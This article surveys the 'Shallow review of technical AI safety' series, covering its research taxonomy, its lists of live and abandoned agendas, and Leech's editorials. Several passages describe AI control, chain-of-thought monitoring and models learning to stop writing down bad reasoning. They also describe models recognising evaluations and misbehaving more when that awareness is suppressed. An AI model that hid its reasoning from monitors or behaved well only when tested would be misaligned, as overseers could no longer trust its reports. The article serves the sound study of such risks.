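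*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, supports the commenter's definition. It defines scalable oversight by the difficulty of evaluating a system directly, and doesn't require AI to do the supervising. The 2024 shallow review dropped the remark about interpretability and kept scalable oversight in the same place, but described it as getting AI to help humans supervise. The 2025 review lists work on debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides to help a judge find the truth, under both "make AI solve it" and black-box safety, and four papers appear in both places.

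The other term was "prosaic alignment", the 2023 name for the companies' training work. Paul Christiano coined it when writing about how to align prosaic AI, meaning AI built with roughly today's methods. By that definition, nearly everything in the review is prosaic alignment. Leech had preferred "blind output alignment" but thought "prosaic alignment" was too well established to change.

In 2024 the authors changed it to "iterative alignment", mainly because they thought a field should generally use names that the people it covers would endorse. They also conceded the point about Christiano in a footnote. The new name is less dismissive, but the entry is not much more diplomatic. It calls the work a "non-agenda" and opens its list of critiques with "hoo boy".

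Another critic, probably Roman Leventov, proposed replacing the tree with a matrix. Its rows would be five levels of system: a single AI, a human and an AI working together, a group of AIs, a society of humans and AIs, and the laboratory that makes the AIs. Its columns would be four stages: design, training, deployment and long-term evolution. Learning from human feedback would go under training, and defences against misuse under deployment. The critic thought almost all the cells were interesting and some were severely under-explored.

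The matrix would sort the reviews' material poorly, though. Most of the agendas concern a single AI system at the design or training stage, so they would fall into two cells, while many of the cells about society would contain the governance work that the reviews leave out. The 2025 multi-agent category covers some of what Leventov wanted without replacing the whole classification.

Leech told readers in 2023 that they were unlikely to like his categories and linked to alternatives. A year later the team admitted that "quite a lot of the juiciest work" was under miscellaneous, so either the categories or the tree structure was wrong. The miscellaneous group included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which all pursue several agendas and so fit no single branch. The 2025 edition dealt with much of this by giving the largest companies their own category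 and spreading other organisations' work across the agendas. It kept the tree but let people and papers appear in several places. Leftover work is still listed under headings such as "other evals" and "other corrigibility".

The team tried to get better categories from AI by testing automated clustering and by asking a model to revise the previous year's categories from the bottom up to fit the new papers, but neither attempt succeeded. They did not publish the rejected categories or describe what was wrong with them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model misunderstood the papers or merely grouped them in ways the team disliked. They were considering more specialised methods, such as converting each paper into a list of numbers that represents its content and grouping papers whose numbers are similar. Meanwhile, they kept the categories they had drafted by hand, and warned that these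 were specific to 2025 and would need adapting in later years.

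## What the reviews judged live, dormant or dead

### The three statuses

Each edition also separates research that is under way from research that has stopped. In 2023, an agenda counted as live if anyone had worked on it recently, even if the work was unpublished. So Gavin Leech and Stag included the theory group at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), although its list of outputs for the year began with "Nothing public". They put agendas they believed had ended in an appendix they called the graveyard. Another appendix, "Meta, mysteries, more", included some agendas whose current state they did not know.

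In 2024 the team began using public output to judge whether an agenda was live. It moved agendas with no public output that year to a separate list for work that might still be active, and kept the graveyard for work it knew to be inactive. For the 2025 edition, according to *Methodology*, the team asked people from most of the agendas it moved whether it had missed anything.

Outsiders can check publication more easily, but the rule makes slow or secretive groups look dormant. ARC would have failed it in 2023, a year before it published work on estimating how often a model will produce a rare output. Conjecture was live in 2023 with a question mark for its outputs, had its own category in 2024, and was on the no-output list in 2025. That list also includes Coordinal Research and Workshop Labs, and Arb Research noted that these organisations were "active otherwise". The status also applies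 to organisations, not their members. Coordinal is Jacques Thibodeau's organisation, and the 2025 edition includes, under another agenda, a post Thibodeau co-wrote on automating AI safety research.

### What is in the graveyards

The 2023 graveyard consists mostly of ideas that predate today's chatbots. They include:

- iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with help from copies of an AI, a new AI learns to imitate the whole team, and the cycle repeats with the new AI as the helper
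- quantilizers, agents that choose at random among the better actions instead of always taking the top-scoring one, because a top score may exploit a flaw in the scoring
- impact measures, which penalise an AI for changing the world more than its task requires
- logical inductors, algorithms that give probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved or disproved, and improve them over time

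The ideas in the graveyard had ended in different ways, and some had hardly ended. Logical induction was a finished result, as its inventors had proved in 2016 that a logical induction algorithm exists. A commenter under the same post asked whether the field had produced even one "bonafide, novel proof" in ten years, and this was an example. Quantilizers are a form of mild optimisation, which has had a live entry in every edition. Leech and Stag wrote that impact measures had become "power aversion", but in another appendix they described the state of research on power aversion as unknown.

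They also redirected readers from iterated amplification to recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI helpers to judge another AI's work. One reader was very surprised not to find iterated amplification in the list, having missed the abbreviation "IDA". An author explained that people no longer used the name much. A commenter objected that the two were separate proposals. Iterated amplification could in principle continue without people once it had a weak but aligned AI to start from, while recursive reward modelling keeps a person involved throughout.

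Sometimes the successor to a dead agenda also died. The reviews listed QACI as the live successor to HCH, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions by consulting copies of themselves. QACI sought a fully mathematical definition of a goal that would be safe to give an AI. It had at least $438,000 in funding in 2023, but it has no entry in the 2025 review.

The 2024 graveyard is mostly about institutions. It includes the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on existential risk that closed that year, and the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Under "Old-school OpenAI", it lists the company's AGI Readiness team, the name "Superalignment" and fourteen people who had left. Several of the fourteen were still working in the field and appear in live entries of *Shallow review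 of technical AI safety, 2024*: Jacob Hilton at ARC, Daniel Kokotajlo for work on models' written reasoning, and Richard Ngo for work on how small agents make up larger ones.

The 2025 graveyard lists half of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, including its work on JEPA, a design for AI that learns by predicting abstract representations instead of words or pixels. It also lists "Science of Evals", with a link to a possible exception. "Science of Evals" probably refers to efforts to make tests of AI as rigorous as measurement in other sciences. If so, its inclusion is hard to reconcile with Leech's editorial, published ten days earlier, in which he welcomed new statistical methods for putting different tests on a common scale.

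### Four agendas across the editions

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | graveyard, as renamed | outputs in several other entries | own entry, 6 outputs |
| Externalised reasoning oversight | live, 2 outputs | no public output | 17 outputs, as chain-of-thought monitoring |
| Superalignment | live, about 30 FTEs | name in graveyard, agenda live with 10 to 50 FTEs | no named successor at OpenAI |
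| Agent foundations | several live entries on agency | MIRI's team in graveyard, other groups live | own entry, 10 outputs |

Work on debate continued even though Leech and Stag listed it in the graveyard, where they wrote that it "is now called Critiques and ERO" (ERO is presumably short for externalised reasoning oversight). In the same edition, they described a collaboration between Anthropic and New York University as "debate 2.0" and listed new work on debate at Google DeepMind. The 2025 entry repeats, almost word for word, the theory of change from a 2023 entry that named Geoffrey Irving, who also co-wrote one of the 2025 outputs. By then, the UK's AI Safety Institute had taken up the approach and published a series of posts on it.

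Externalised reasoning oversight changed more. In 2023 it was an Anthropic project to make models reason in readable language, then penalise reasoning that seemed dangerous or discard the models that produced it. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all funding chain-of-thought monitoring, which looks for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Neither researcher named in the 2023 entry appears in the new one. A likely reason for the revival is that in late 2024 AI companies began releasing models trained to reason at length, so there was much more reasoning to monitor.

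The new agenda also rejects penalising bad thoughts, which was part of the old one. Its theory of change depends on the model's written reasoning staying clear under training pressure, but a model penalised for bad thoughts can learn to stop writing them down. Treating the two as a single agenda with a quiet year in the middle would hide this reversal.

Superalignment was OpenAI's plan to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then have it help align more powerful systems. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, which Leech and Stag valued at around 100 million dollars. The 2024 edition put only the team's name in the graveyard, and a reader asked whether the team was gone too. An author replied that some of its members were continuing related work. The reader cited press reports that OpenAI had dissolved the team,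 that its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left, and that Leike had complained that the team wasn't getting the promised computing power even before it was dissolved. The reader added that they had seen no new work from OpenAI towards an automated alignment researcher.

The author maintained that OpenAI's Alignment Science team was continuing something relevant, but said the main point was that the agenda was alive elsewhere. The reader immediately agreed with the main point. The reader had the stronger argument about OpenAI itself, because the author named no project there with the same goal. The 2025 edition lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None". It also lists a Google DeepMind team working on automated alignment research, and posts by independent researchers on the same subject.

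Agent foundations, the study of what agents and goals are in mathematical terms, also continued after work on it ended at MIRI, the organization best known for it. The 2024 review notes beside MIRI's graveyard entry that some of the team were still working on alignment elsewhere. The 2025 entry names two former MIRI researchers, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, but much of the work it lists is by other people. Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal agents, wrote or co-wrote at least four of the ten outputs.

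### Verdicts that readers reversed

Readers' objections changed some verdicts within days. The 2023 edition had treated manual reverse engineering, which means tracing by hand how parts of a model carry out a computation, as finished or fading. A researcher who had trained under Neel Nanda replied that three quarters of the work by Nanda's recent students was of this kind, and that many model components were still unstudied. "You're clearly right, thanks," an author answered, and the entry now describes the work as "alive and well" and links three papers. In 2025 reverse engineering had 33 listed outputs.

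Steven Byrnes studies how the brain produces social and moral instincts, in the hope of building something similar into AI. The 2024 edition left out his agenda, although he had published enough that year to qualify. Byrnes mentioned the omission in a comment and linked an account of his current work. The authors then restored the entry.

Both corrections were made because someone who knew the work read the post and pointed out the error. Researchers outside LessWrong are less likely to do that, so errors about their work probably last longer. The team's 2025 checks should catch some of these errors, but only for agendas already on its list.

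### What the editorials got right

Leech has also published an editorial with each edition. It was part of the post in 2023 and 2024 and a separate essay in 2025. The 2025 essay had about 250 points on LessWrong, compared with about 190 for that year's review.

In 2023 Leech wrote that the field had no agreed plan and was in effect going to combine a dozen partial methods that worked on weaker systems, such as training on human feedback, careful selection of data, confinement and some automated alignment research, "and hope". Two years later he still thought this was the world's real strategy, and that everyone admitted the individual methods were weak. He also complained that AI companies do not disclose which defences they combine. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the defences share a weakness, and testers hired to attack them may not know which one stopped an attack. If one trick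 defeats several defences at once, having many of them gives much less protection than it seems to.

He also wrote in 2023, with low confidence, that interpretability probably had enough people. A footnote in the same post quotes a counterargument from Niplav, who compared interpretability to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people and serves as a benchmark for other charities. Niplav argued that interpretability is reasonably tractable, useful in many scenarios and able to absorb almost unlimited effort with slowly diminishing returns. People kept joining the field. The 2025 edition estimates 100 to 200 FTEs for reverse engineering alone, against about 80 for a broader entry in 2023. These figures don't show whether the extra people would have done more good elsewhere.

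Leech's third claim, that the big companies were "betting the farm on scalable oversight", has held up less well. He warned that this approach would work only if capabilities did not jump suddenly and models did not irreversibly learn the wrong lesson. Within a year, OpenAI dissolved the team most identified with the approach. Anthropic and Google DeepMind still have scalable oversight teams, but the 2025 edition lists them beside teams for interpretability, control and evaluations, so these companies seem to be dividing their effort among several approaches.

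### The turn towards control

The 2024 editorial said that a turn "towards control instead of alignment" was continuing. Alignment tries to give an AI good aims, while control tries to get useful work from an AI safely even if its aims are bad. Leech said he had noted this turn the year before, though the 2023 editorial does not mention it. The 2025 review supports the claim that the turn was continuing. In 2023 and 2024 the control entry listed only people at Redwood Research, which developed the approach. In 2025 it also listed the UK's AI Safety Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with 22 outputs.

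One reader thought relying on control was giving up. The reader argued that people could not permanently control something smarter than themselves that wanted to be free, which "doesn't even work on my toddler", and that control worked only because current models were not yet smart enough to defeat it. Another commenter replied that control widens the safety margin, because it might catch a model that is only just capable of escaping, and people could meanwhile use increasingly capable models to speed up alignment research.

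Both sides accept that control works on weaker models, but they disagree about how useful the extra time is. That depends on whether AI systems under control can make real progress on alignment before stronger ones arrive. A commenter on the 2025 edition suggested that control might do harm, because it prevents the small early disasters that would warn people of a larger one. This objection assumes that people would heed such warnings.

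### The 2025 essay

Leech thought that AI models had become much more impressive in 2025 but not proportionally more useful. They had improved at what companies trained them for, such as coding, but not hugely at anything else. He guessed that only about a fifth of the apparent progress was a real increase in general ability, and attributed the rest to test questions leaking into training data, training aimed at particular tests or narrow uses, and human cheating. As evidence against his view, he noted that progress was as fast as ever on three composite measures of AI ability, which he trusted more than ordinary benchmarks, and that companies had stronger systems than they released.

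He had low confidence in the split, and nobody could easily check it. He also thought that AI had so far contributed to research only by drawing new implications from known facts and techniques. That claim is easier to test, and AI mathematics in 2026 has already gone well beyond it.

Leech publicly changed his mind about character training, which shapes a model's personality. He had considered it separate from alignment training and less important, but was no longer sure, mainly because of the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can become bad in many unrelated ways. He thought this was good news on balance. If bad traits occur together in a model, good ones may too, and training a model to have a decent character might then improve its behaviour in situations nobody trained it for.

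He wanted to finish with a single number for the year's net change in safety, weighing better alignment and control against more dangerous capabilities, but said he couldn't. In his account, newer models refused more malicious requests, but they also acted more independently and noticed more often that they were being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised evaluations 58% of the time, against 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Sonnet, misbehaviour on some artificial tests rose from zero to between 1% and 9%. Good scores had therefore partly reflected the model's knowledge that it was being tested, which makes any sum of such scores unreliable.

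### Does a long list look like progress?

Before the 2024 edition was published, someone told Leech and his co-authors that they should not publish it, because its length would fool people into thinking there had been a lot of progress. They still thought the review was worth doing, but accepted the danger. They warned readers that it was "an exercise in quantity", that "activity is not the same as progress", and that readers had to consider whether the work actually helps.

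Sparse coding, the line of work that includes sparse autoencoders, has 44 outputs in the 2025 edition, more than any other interpretability agenda. That same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and said it was making research on them a lower priority. Members of that team now advocate "pragmatic interpretability", which uses simpler tools on concrete safety problems and has three outputs in the review. Judging the two approaches by their number of outputs would therefore give the opposite impression from the one DeepMind's researchers had formed.

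Critical papers also make the list longer. One of the 44 papers found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which counts against a method meant to reveal what is really inside a model. Arb Research listed it both as an output and as a critique. The critiques also include the DeepMind post and one whose title says the bubble "has popped" but the method is still promising. A reader who gets as far as the critiques will therefore find the warning.

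Despite the negative results, other papers on the list found that sparse autoencoders can help steer models or remove knowledge from them, and Leech reported that a large company was using them to detect personal information. The reviews' rough estimates of the number of people working on the method were 10 to 50 FTEs in 2024 and 50 to 100 in 2025, which give no clear sign that researchers abandoned it. The series has no verdict on sparse coding for 2026 because the edition covering that year is not out.
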